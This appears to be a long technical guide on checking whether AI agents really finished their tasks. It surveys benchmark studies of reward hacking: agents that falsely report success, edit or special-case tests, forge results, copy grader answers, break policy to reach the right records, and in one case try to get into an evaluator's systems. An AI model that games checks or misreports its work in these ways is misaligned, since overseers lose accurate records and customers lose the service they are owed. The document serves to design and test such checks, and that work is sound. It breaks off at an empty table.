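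In software, tests can check both that a problem is fixed and that nothing else broke. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 reported problems, each with a known repair, from 12 open-source projects. Every problem has at least one test that fails before the repair and passes after it, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing features still work. OpenAI calls the two kinds FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS, and the model has no access to either. Pairing them is a good idea, even though specific test sets can have serious faults. OpenAI flagged 27.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro as broken.

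Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests on each project before and after the known fix and discarded any problem for which no test changed from fail to pass. A supervisor can check a resolution criterion the same way. When the auditor runs the refund query on the original 50 conversations, the query should find the 10 errors. If it finds none, an agent could meet the criterion by doing nothing.

### Why a successful tool call is not enough

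There is good evidence that confirming an agent made the right sort of tool call and received no error is a poor substitute for checking the database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, to test 18 models on 507 workflows in retail, travel, car insurance and two companies' internal support desks. Each model attempted every workflow 20 times, starting from the same records each time. A simulated user supplied missing details only when asked. A program then compared the final records with the required ones.

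For 12 of the models, Li and colleagues asked how many failed runs would have looked complete to someone who couldn't see the records. Of 121,680 runs, 79,853 failed.

| What the run showed | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The final message signalled completion and asked no question | 84.9% |
| The agent had also made at least one tool call that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

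About two thirds of the failures would have passed all three of these weak checks, but that doesn't mean every tool call had worked. Li and colleagues also sorted failures by their main visible fault. On average, 79.9% of a model's failures contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. The fault could come well before the last tool response. In another 10.3% (about 30% in car insurance), the agent changed records without such a fault but still left them wrong. The study reports the weak signals only for failed runs, so we can't tell from it how often a run that looks complete really is.

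The records also show why a criterion needs exact values. A field held the wrong value in 77.6% of failures, and in 43.3% the agent made a change the task did not call for. A required change was missing in only 25.4%, so a check for missing changes alone would have passed about three quarters of the failures.

In one run, an employee with read-only access to an application asked for permission to make changes. The agent requested the higher level, received an error, and told him it had updated his access. If the criterion had been "the employee has access to the application", the run would have passed, because he already had read-only access. The benchmark's program instead looked for a row with the new access level and found none.

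Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of a well-specified criterion. A traveller asks for a quiet room. The booking's list of special requests starts empty, and the support ticket is open. When the agent finishes, the list must contain the request for a room away from lifts and ice machines, and the ticket must be marked solved with the correct resolution. The agent may reach this state by any sequence of steps. A test that required a fixed sequence of tool calls would wrongly fail an agent that read the ticket first or skipped a redundant lookup.

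The agent must also tell the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee the room. No database field records whether it did, so an LLM judge reads the reply and answers one yes-or-no question about it. The agent's words affect the verdict only on this point, and the judge does not assess whether the booking changed.

Sometimes the correct outcome is that a record stays unchanged. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a request to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allowed only with a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. A traveller satisfaction survey would probably have missed the problem.

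### Claims that leave no end state

Some work, such as reading 80 files, changes nothing that a later query could find, so the action log is the only evidence of what the agent opened. A command to open a file proves little by itself, so Smyth and colleagues looked for the file's text in the tools' outputs. Even that shows only that the text reached the model. The criterion for a file review should therefore be "the full text of every file appears in the tool outputs", with no requirement that the agent understood it.

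The end state may not show the order of events. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can violate policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state. To catch this, someone has to compare the time of the tool call with the time of the customer's reply.

For other claims, the database and the log are not enough, and someone has to take a measurement. If an agent says it made a web page faster, the scaffold or a colleague should time the page, because a figure from the agent's own timing is another self-report. The refund table shows only that the shop's system recorded a payment, so the shop can also check the payment company's monthly statement to see whether the money left the account. Comparing the two is too slow to do for every conversation, but it would reveal faults in the table.

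### Reaching the goal and reporting it

In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox workflows, the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's final message. An agent that issues the right refund but tells the customer the refund was refused would pass. Li and colleagues accept this to avoid a judge's errors, but their pass rates therefore don't measure honesty.

*Done, But Not Sure* uses a program to record separately, for each attempt in a simulated house, whether the agent reached the goal and whether it also filed a correct report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of attempts. But Doubao both reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1% of attempts, compared with 17.4% for InternVL, mainly because InternVL often carried on without reporting. A single combined score would have made InternVL look less than half as good as Doubao at the tasks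 themselves.

A small gap between the two scores can also hide unreliable reporting. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of only 4.1 points but filed false reports in 69.9% of attempts. Its gap was small because it seldom reached the goal and so had few successes that it could fail to report. A supervisor therefore needs a separate count of false reports.

An experiment in the same study shows how a ticket about false reports could close too early. After each action, the researchers told the agents whether an object was out of reach or the way was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and the share of tasks it both completed and correctly reported rose by only 0.9 points. The refund ticket guards against this by counting missing refunds as well as false announcements.

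For each model, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress. In that setting, checking whether anything relevant had changed would catch most of them. The same check would be nearly useless in ThinkingBox, where the agent had made a call to change records in most of the failed runs. A designer should find out which pattern an agent's failures follow before relying on such a simple check.

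### Who controls the record and the verdict

In ThinkingBox, a separate service loads the starting records and collects the final ones through functions the agent never sees. A live refund agent can't be separated from the evidence this completely, because its job is to issue refunds, which add rows to the refund table. It should be able to create a row only by making a payment, and it shouldn't be able to edit the query, the list of cases or the status of the ticket about its own behaviour.

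The ticket should name one person or program that may close it. The agent can propose closure and point to the evidence, which may save the auditor time. The auditor then runs the query and should be able to interpret the result without the agent's explanation. If the explanation changes the verdict while the records stay the same, the criterion fails the talk-only test.

Sometimes the auditor can't get a result, for example when the refund table is offline. Counting this as a pass would close the ticket without confirming the refund, while counting it as a fail could cause a duplicate refund. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures in their published scores, which is simple but penalizes the agent for faults in the equipment. Microsoft's researchers, who used the same kind of check in training, replaced the attempts lost to system errors. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documentation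 describes a version that reports these errors separately.

An agent could exploit the label "could not be checked". Suppose it starts sending some customers vouchers through a system that the query doesn't cover. If the auditor replaces these cases with the next ones, the agent could avoid ever failing. The auditor should replace a case only if the agent's actions had nothing to do with why it couldn't be checked. If the agent's choice made the case impossible to check, the auditor should count it as an error.

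### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the correction had no effect and the agent still makes an error in 20% of refund conversations. The chance that one conversation is error-free is 0.8, so the chance of 14 error-free conversations in a row is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Fourteen is the smallest number that brings this chance below 5%, a common but arbitrary limit.

Fourteen clean conversations are therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 20%. They are poor evidence that it's below 5%, because an agent with a 5% error rate would produce such a run 49% of the time. In general, the number of clean cases needed to support a rate below *p* is

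*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

For a rate below 5%, this gives 59 cases, and for a rate below one in a thousand it gives 2,995. Counting ordinary cases is therefore impractical as a way to show that an agent has stopped doing something rare and disastrous. It is better to remove the permission that made the disaster possible, or to recreate the conditions in a test copy of the system.

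The 4.4% is the chance of a clean run if nothing has changed, not the chance that nothing has changed after a clean run. The latter also depends on how likely the correction was to work. Suppose the agent only apologised, and the supervisor gives that a 10% chance of having eliminated the errors. After 14 clean conversations, there is still a 28% chance that the agent is unchanged. If an engineer had instead added a check that was 90% likely to eliminate the errors, the chance would be only 0.5%.

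These calculations assume a single test. Suppose the supervisor looks at 14 conversations, finds an error, tells the agent to do better, and looks at the next 14, continuing until a set is clean. If the agent never improves, the chance of wrongly closing the ticket within ten sets is 1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁰, or 36%. Closing the ticket as soon as any 14 consecutive conversations are clean raises that chance to about 73% over the same 140 conversations.

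The supervisor can avoid this by choosing the window before the work starts. If the criterion turns out to be faulty, perhaps because it rejects refunds paid as store credit, the supervisor should correct it and start a new count. Any failed window should stay on the ticket. Another attempt should require a longer run, or at least a change to the agent that gives some reason to expect a different result.

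Requiring 59 conversations without an error is strict. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would meet that criterion only 55% of the time. Allowing one error in 93 conversations protects equally well against an error rate of 5% or more, and the agent with a 1% error rate would pass 76% of the time. A shop with enough refunds should probably choose the longer window.

### Which cases count

The formula also assumes that the conversations are a random sample of the agent's work. Suppose the refund agent fails only on gift-card purchases, which make up a fifth of its refunds, and fails on them every time. Fourteen randomly chosen conversations would still all be clean only 4.4% of the time. But if the supervisor picked one purchase at random and tested it 14 times, all 14 results would be clean 80% of the time.

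Real agents' failures cluster this way. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts on ThinkingBox. It passed all 20 attempts on 241 of the 507 workflows and none on 106. If every workflow had been equally hard for it, it would probably not have passed all 20 attempts on any of them. Repeating a case shows how reliable the agent is on that case, but a claim about its work in general needs many different cases.

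The agent may influence which cases the auditor sees. If it can hand conversations to a person, it could hand over every gift-card refund and have a perfect record on the rest. Handing them over may be sensible, and treating it as an error would teach the agent to attempt refunds it can't make. But the auditor shouldn't count those conversations as clean either. The list of cases should come from the shop's record of returned goods, which includes every customer who is owed money, whether or not the agent dealt with them. The auditor can then see how many cases the agent handed over and what kind they were.

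If the agent handed over all the gift-card refunds during the window, or if none came up, as might happen after the holidays, the auditor could test the agent on gift-card refunds in a copy of the system. Without that test, the ticket should close only for other purchases.

### Outcomes that arrive late

One customer in ThinkingBox was waiting for a $745 stand mixer that was 15 days late and stuck with the carrier. The agent opened a ticket and marked it solved within five seconds, according to the system's timestamps. The correct status was "on hold", because Li and colleagues treat the case as active until the carrier resolves it. The agent had done most of what it could that day, but the outcome that mattered to the customer was still unknown.

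Early evidence that an agent succeeded can turn out to be wrong. A refund may appear in the table at once and then fail at the customer's bank a week later. When the early evidence is good, the auditor can close the ticket provisionally, as long as the ticket states what remains unknown, when the answer is due and which query will provide it. This lets people move on to other work without treating the matter as settled.

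The waiting time applies to each conversation, so the last one needs as long a wait as the first. Suppose 20% of customers eventually complain, but only a quarter of those complaints arrive within a week. An auditor who checks after one week will see a complaint rate of 5% and may conclude that the agent has improved when nothing has changed. Until its waiting time is over, a conversation without a complaint should be recorded as "could not be checked".

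An ordinary scheduled program should run the later query. Microsoft Research reports that agents told to wait for a change either check too often or give up after a few attempts. If no result arrives by the due date, the ticket should reopen automatically, because otherwise a forgotten query has the same effect as a good result.

After final closure, the shop should correct any missing refund it finds, but a single error shouldn't reopen the ticket, because even an agent with a 2% error rate will make mistakes regularly. If the auditor samples 50 refund conversations a month and reopens the ticket at four or more errors, that agent's ticket would be reopened in about 2% of months. The monthly chance rises to 75% for an agent with a 10% error rate and 99% for one that has gone back to 20%.

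A new model, a rewritten instruction file or a removed hook should also prompt a recheck, even if the monthly samples look good, because the 59 clean conversations came from the earlier version.

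## How agents pass a check without doing the work, and how to test the check

A criterion based on records stops an agent from closing a ticket by merely promising to do the work. But an agent that can edit files, run programs and search the internet may be able to produce the right record without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking when it earns the agent a reward. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call the same thing "cheating" when it happens in evaluations. They define it as exploiting a gap between what a task "is intended to measure and its implementation". The definition doesn't mention the agent's intentions, which suits a designer because a customer whose refund never arrives is in the same position whether the agent cheated deliberately or misread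 the rules.

Checks also reject correct work, and a designer who closes loopholes without watching for this may make it worse.

### How agents get past checks

An agent can pass the tests it can see by writing code that fits only those tests. If a test expects 3 for the input 7, the agent can add a line that returns 3 whenever the input is 7. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents use such tricks when no honest solution can pass. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and had a model change the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and point out any test that was wrong, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

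GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short algorithm problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9%. Some agents added a special case for the input in the test. Others wrote functions that counted their own calls so they could return two different answers for the same input, or returned an object that counts as equal to anything. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

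An agent gains nothing by editing a test if the grader restores the original before scoring, as SWE-bench Verified's does. CAISI found several models editing that benchmark's tests, but the edits never worked. Other benchmarks have left their tests exposed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could score 100% without solving any tasks by substituting a test that always passes.

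Agents also forge records. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to prepare data, train a statistical model on it and report the model's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program and saw that the program never opened the model file. It then submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file. The submission passed the visible checks, and Thaman's grader detected the forgery only by recomputing the results on hidden data.

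Sometimes the agent finds the answer instead of working it out. CAISI caught GPT-5 looking up published solutions to hacking challenges, and OpenAI's o3 downloading a later version of the software it was supposed to repair that already contained the fix. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 had to search a large log file for certain entries, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, it found the grader's answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them, using only two calls. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 did the search itself, so an agent that takes a shortcut may still be able to do the work.

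The hardest cases to catch are those where the agent reaches the correct end state by a forbidden route. In one CAISI test, an agent had to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular software flaw. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with endless random data. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so the agent passed.

### Right result, broken rules

When a customer service agent passes a check by forbidden means, it has usually broken a company policy. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the published reward for tau2-bench gives no weight to policy compliance.

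In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for violations in runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. They used GPT-5 as a judge and gave it the policy, the correct solution and the full transcript. The table shows how many runs succeeded and how many did so without a violation.

| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, no violation | Airline, all successes | Airline, no violation |
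|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation, depending on the model and the setting. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on the ordinary score but did worse once violations counted.

Those percentages cover more than forbidden actions. Cao and colleagues also counted false or unsupported statements to the customer, ignored preferences and unanswered questions as violations. They checked all 131 suspect airline successes by hand and confirmed about 95% of them, but forbidden actions made up only 24 to 35% of the violations in those cases. Most of the rest were false statements about the policy or the customer's data. These statements matter, and a database check can't detect them, but they are a different problem from an agent that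 breaks a rule to get the right result. A designer should count the two separately, because blocking the forbidden tool call would fix only the rule-breaking.

### How much cheating to expect

Measured rates of cheating range from near zero to more than half, mainly because researchers have counted different things. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. The UK AI Security Institute counted every attempt to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, successful or not. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates for five models, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

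| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5's passes on software tasks with no honest way to pass | 54–76% |
| *BAITBENCH* | Runs that took a planted shortcut or otherwise hacked the reward | 57.1% |
| The Decoder | Cybersecurity runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8–14.1% |
| Thaman | Runs with an exploit, on tasks with an honest solution | 0–13.9% |
| Hamin and Edelman | Logged runs in which cheating produced a success (lower bounds) | 0.1–4.8% |

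For an ordinary task with a reasonably well-built check, the lower rows are the better guide. But when Thaman made his tasks harder, with more data and tighter limits, and left the available shortcuts the same, all 13 models cheated more often. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.2%, which could be chance for a single model. A low cheating rate on easy test tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on hard ones.

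An impossible task can have worse effects than a false pass. A configuration error once made an AISI test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Telling agents not to cheat doesn't reliably stop them. The strictest of the four prompts that Zhong and colleagues tried cut GPT-5's cheating on short problems from 92% to 1%, but on the larger software tasks a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%. In *BAITBENCH*, instructions that stressed valid results lowered the rate by 6.2 percentage points.

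Changing the environment reduced exploits more. Thaman restricted which files the agent could read, protected the grader, varied the intermediate results and verified each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). His detector uses fixed rules, so it may have missed new exploits that agents switched to.

### Why small leaks matter in training

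A trick that works in 5% of attempts adds at most five points to an evaluation score. The same trick can do much more damage in training, which reinforces whatever behavior earned a reward.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent solves a task in 10% of its attempts and passes by a trick in another 5%. The other 85% fail. Of every 15 rewarded attempts, 5 used the trick, so a third of the rewarded attempts teach it. If *h* is the share of attempts that pass honestly and *t* the share that pass by a trick, the trick's share of the rewarded attempts is

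*t* / (*h* + *t*)

With *t* fixed at 5%, this share depends heavily on how hard the task is:

| Attempts that pass honestly | Share of rewarded attempts that teach the trick |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0% | 100% |

Wrongly rejecting good work makes the problem worse. If the check in the original example also fails one in five honest solutions, only 8% of attempts are honest solutions that earn a reward, and the trick's share of rewards rises from 33% to 38%.

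How far the trick then spreads depends on what the model learns from each reward. In the simplest case, training makes honest solutions and tricks more common by the same factor, so there is still one trick for every two honest solutions. By the time every attempt passes, a third of attempts use the trick, up from 5% at the start. That share could easily be higher, because each task may take different knowledge to solve while one trick can work on all of them, so the trick gets rewarded more often. It could also be lower if honest skill carries over between tasks and the trick works on only a few.

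Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models trained from the same base model fits this account. R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9% of runs, while V3 cheated in 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

A designer needs to know what share of passes are false, rather than what share of attempts are false passes. If an agent tricks a check in 1% of its attempts, the check may be fine for tasks the agent usually solves. But on tasks it solves only 1% of the time, half of its rewards would come from the trick.

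### When the check rejects correct work

Like SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a command line, had many broken tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gives average pass rates across agents before and after repairs. The rate rose from 5% to 80% on one programming task, from 5% to 67% on another, and from 5% to 69% on a task that involved training an image classifier. Anyone who took the old scores as a measure of ability would have concluded that agents could hardly do these tasks.

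The same repairs revealed that the grader had accepted wrong outputs on one task because a faulty setup had left it with no correct answer to compare against. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

Some tasks reject good work because the instructions leave out something the answer key assumes. For *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated tau-bench into Japanese and found about 10% of its airline and retail tasks invalid. In one type of invalid task, the customer has several payment cards and never says which to use, so an agent passes only if it happens to pick the card in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% of attempts at the six faulty airline tasks in the English version and 78% in the repaired Japanese version. Translation doesn't explain the rise, since the model's score on the other airline tasks fell from 95% to 85%.

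Estimates of how many tasks are faulty vary with the benchmark's version and what counts as a fault. *Benchmark*, a page on a Princeton University leaderboard site, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) attributes some apparent agent errors to ambiguity in the written policy. The March 2026 release of the benchmark changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven the study had found to be affected, but left the policy's wording unchanged. That may make the test fairer, but a company that did the same would still be serving customers under an ambiguous policy.

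A check can also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

The same benchmark can produce both false passes and false failures. In an audit that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with an incorrect repair. That figure dates from 2025 and covers only false passes, so subtracting it from a score would not reliably give the true score.

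### Rubrics graded by a model

Much of what a designer cares about, such as whether an explanation is clear, has no test that a program can run. A common solution is a rubric, a written list of criteria that an LLM judge scores one by one. In the simplest form described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the reward is the weighted sum of those scores.

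If the judge reads only the agent's text, even a rubric with several separate criteria tests only what the agent wrote. Suppose a rubric for the refund agent has four criteria: it looked up the order, refunded the right amount, explained the refund clearly, and was polite. An agent that does nothing can write a clear and polite message saying that it looked up the order and issued the refund. A judge that believes the message gives it full marks. More specific criteria don't solve this. The judges that Advani tested did no better with a checklist.

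The designer can have a program check the first two criteria against the action log and the refund table. The false message then still earns half the marks, even though the agent issued no refund. To avoid this, the designer can multiply the scores instead of adding them, or give no marks for the explanation unless the refund exists.

Shan and Shao point out that a rubric's phrasing and format can change a judge's scores, and they describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one version of the criteria. Using several versions should therefore make it harder for an agent to raise its score with a particular phrase, but it won't catch a false claim that satisfies every version.

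Model-graded criteria can still be useful. Cao and colleagues gave their judge the policy and the correct solution, and when they checked the suspect successes by hand, most of its accusations were correct. But that check didn't measure how many violations the judge missed. The talk-only test is worth running on each criterion separately. If the judge's answer to "looked up the order" changes from no to yes when only the agent's message changes, a program should check that criterion instead of a model.

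### Testing the check itself

Before any agent trains against the check, a designer can find many of these faults by running the check on a few attempts whose correct verdict is already known.

| Test attempt | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | The check rewards an unchanged record |
| Does nothing and claims success | Fail | Words can satisfy the check |
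| Tries, fails and says so | Fail | The check mistakes effort or partial work for success |
| Known good solution | Pass | The check or the test setting is broken |
| Correct but unusual solution | Pass | The check requires one method, not the result |

The attempt that claims success should never score higher than the honest failure. (Whether the honest failure should earn something for its honesty is a separate decision about the reward.)

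In an invented example, the designer writes 20 cases for the refund agent. The shop owes a refund in 16 of them. In the other 4 it doesn't, and the agent should explain why. The check compares the refund table with the correct one.

- The three attempts that do no useful work each pass the 4 cases in which the table should stay unchanged. That makes 12 false passes out of 60.
- The known good solution passes all 20 cases.
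- The unusual solution gives store credit in 6 cases, with the customer's agreement and within the shop's rules. The check fails all 6, which makes 6 false fails out of 40.

The check got 82 of 100 verdicts right, but that figure is much less useful than the two error rates. All 12 false passes come from the same 4 cases, and the cause is obvious on inspection. The designer can repair the check by requiring the action log to show that the agent looked up the order, requiring the message to the customer to give the right reason, and accepting store credit when the customer has agreed to it. The designer then has to rerun every test attempt, because a repair can easily introduce a new error.

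Slightly damaging a good solution is also a useful test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) corrupted one database change in a passing run from the original τ-bench, and the score fell from 1 to 0, as it should. The designer can add one attempt for each known trick, such as editing the test or copying the answer from a nearby file. Zhu and colleagues tried printing the entire database, which passes 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks because the graders for those tasks only look for a piece of text somewhere in the reply.

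Zhong and colleagues screened their impossible tests in much the same way. They ran each altered SWE-bench test on an empty change and on the original repair, both of which should have failed. They discarded 8.8% of the tests with one wrong value and 3.4% of the contradictory ones because at least one of the two passed.

Results that look too good are also suspect. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, the benchmark of software flaws, agents consistently passed the check for one type of attack. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could pass by contacting the server directly, without attacking anything. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

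### The agent that did nothing

In the best-known result of such a test, also from Zhu and colleagues, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. It also passed 6% of the retail tasks. In all the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is therefore the same as the starting one, so an agent can pass without reading the request.

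The flaw doesn't seem to have been fully fixed. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes the scoring in the March 2026 release of tau2-bench. Airline tasks are still scored on the final database and any facts the agent must state, so an agent that does nothing should still pass tasks that require no database changes and no stated facts. Retail tasks can now include extra conditions that an LLM judge checks, but only 40 of the 112 tasks that use this scoring have any. The release also changed many of the airline tasks, so the share that a do-nothing agent passes could now be higher or lower than 38%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that doing nothing still passes 5 of 115 retail tasks in the original τ-bench.

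Yano and colleagues report that an agent that sends nothing may now get no score, because tau-bench treats repeated empty responses as equipment faults and leaves those runs out of the average. This exclusion can inflate a model's score. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that ended half of its airline runs with empty responses, scored 93.3%, but only 28.7% when the researchers counted those responses as failures. An agent that writes "Sorry, I can't help with that" to every customer would avoid the exclusion and could still pass tasks.

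### Fresh cases and random audits

A check that passes all these tests can still fail later, because agents change and training pushes them towards whatever the check misses. Hidden test cases help. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests giving these cases different values from the ones the agent can see, so that a program with memorised answers fails.

When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but didn't stop the other ways of cheating. Thaman's results suggest that agents may also cheat more when they can't check their own work. His longer tasks had up to seven steps, and exploit rates rose sharply at five, the first length that included a step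 the agent couldn't check for itself. Longer tasks are also harder, which may explain part of the rise. A sensible compromise is to give the agent some tests to work with and base the verdict on others. For refunds, the hidden cases could use new orders, amounts and reasons for return. The designer needs to replace the hidden cases from time to time, since an agent that trains on their verdicts will gradually fit them too.

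Random audits catch problems that no one wrote a test for, but small audits miss rare ones. If cheating produces a success in 0.3% of runs, as CAISI found on one benchmark, a sample of 50 runs has a 14% chance of including such a case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,000 runs. CAISI therefore had several models read every transcript and sent the suspicious ones to people. The models did better when they were given the intended solution and examples of what to look for.

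People should also read some of the runs that the models did not flag. In ImpossibleBench, monitoring models caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% on the larger software tasks. Thaman read 50 unflagged runs and found no cheating, but if nearly 6% of unflagged runs involved cheating, a sample of 50 would still contain none one time in twenty. Cheating at that rate would roughly double his overall figure of 6.5%.

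The auditor needs better evidence than the check had, such as the payment company's statement or a careful reading of the code. Auditing a sample of the passes shows how many are false, and comparing this with the pass rate over time gives the clearest warning that an agent is learning the check and not the work. In this invented example, the check never rejects good work:

| Month | Attempts that pass the check | Passes the auditor confirms | Real success rate |
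|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| 2 | 55% | 65% | 36% |
| 3 | 70% | 51% | 36% |

The pass rate has risen by 30 percentage points, but the agent is no better at the work. Zhou saw the same pattern in the model that trained on its own verdicts.

The designer should first rule out an innocent explanation, that someone repaired the check. If a repair in month 2 stopped the check from rejecting good work, the pass rate would rise while the real success rate stayed the same, and the auditor would still confirm most of the passes. The designer should keep a dated record of every change to the check, and run the old and new versions on the same attempts before comparing months.

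## Outcome rewards in training and how to keep reports honest

A well-tested outcome check stops training from rewarding an agent for work it only claims to have done, but it doesn't make the agent's reports more accurate. If a refund agent's reward depends only on the refund table, the agent earns 0 for a failed payment whether it admits the failure or tells its supervisor that the money has been sent. The reward doesn't favor the true report, so what the agent says after a failure depends on habits it learned elsewhere.

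The side effect is worse when an agent that admits failure gives up its chance of a pass. Suppose an agent has an answer with a 5% chance of being right. Submitting it earns an average reward of 0.05, and saying "I couldn't do this" earns 0. Training will favour the guess, along with the confident message that usually accompanies a finished job.

### What outcome rewards do to honesty

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect on mathematics problems. They used a model to make some problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a figure that the solution needs. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They trained four small models on answerable problems, with a reward only for correct answers, and all four became less likely to give that reply. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused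 to answer 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across three such sets, no trained model refused more than 16%.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" only on those, raised the refusal rate on unanswerable problems from 8% to 85%. The model's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school problems and from 57% to 50% on a competition set. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, despite training only on mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the model may just have learned to refuse anything that wasn't a maths problem.

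An overconfident model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, can fall simply because the model gets more answers right. This happened in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, again rewarding only correct answers. Calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. When a model is consistently overconfident, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, so confidence rose from about 93% to 100%. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

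Damani and colleagues cite two studies that offer better counter-evidence, one by Yoon and colleagues and one by Mei and colleagues. Both found that models trained to reason can improve their calibration by reflecting at length, although Mei and colleagues also found that deeper reasoning can increase overconfidence. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model less honest, and much depends on which statements the training rewards.

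### When training teaches a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward will teach a model to make claims that nobody checks. In their opening example, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure by running the function on that input. No test can confirm CORRECT, because the function may have a bug that the tests miss. An agent's report that a job is finished and has nothing wrong with it is the same kind of claim as CORRECT.

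Let the reward be *b* for CORRECT, with no check, *r* for a counterexample that works, and 0 for one that doesn't. On a buggy program, CORRECT is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding counterexamples, so it earns *pr* on average. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. It should therefore favour honesty when

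*pr* / *b* > 1

and bluffing when the ratio is below 1. A model that finds a working counterexample 70% of the time, for example, needs a reward for it more than 1.43 times as large as the reward for CORRECT.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven setups. Two used code models, and four used logic puzzles in which the model was given facts and rules and had to say whether a statement followed from them. The model could earn *b* by saying, without proof, that the statement followed. To earn *r* for saying that it didn't, the model had to list everything that did follow. The seventh setup used school mathematics and reversed the roles, so that the safe answer was "I don't know". A run counted as surviving if the model still made the honest attempt in at least 60% of cases at the end, and as collapsed if it did so in at most 20%.

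| Setup | Success rate before training | Ratio at which every run collapsed | Ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
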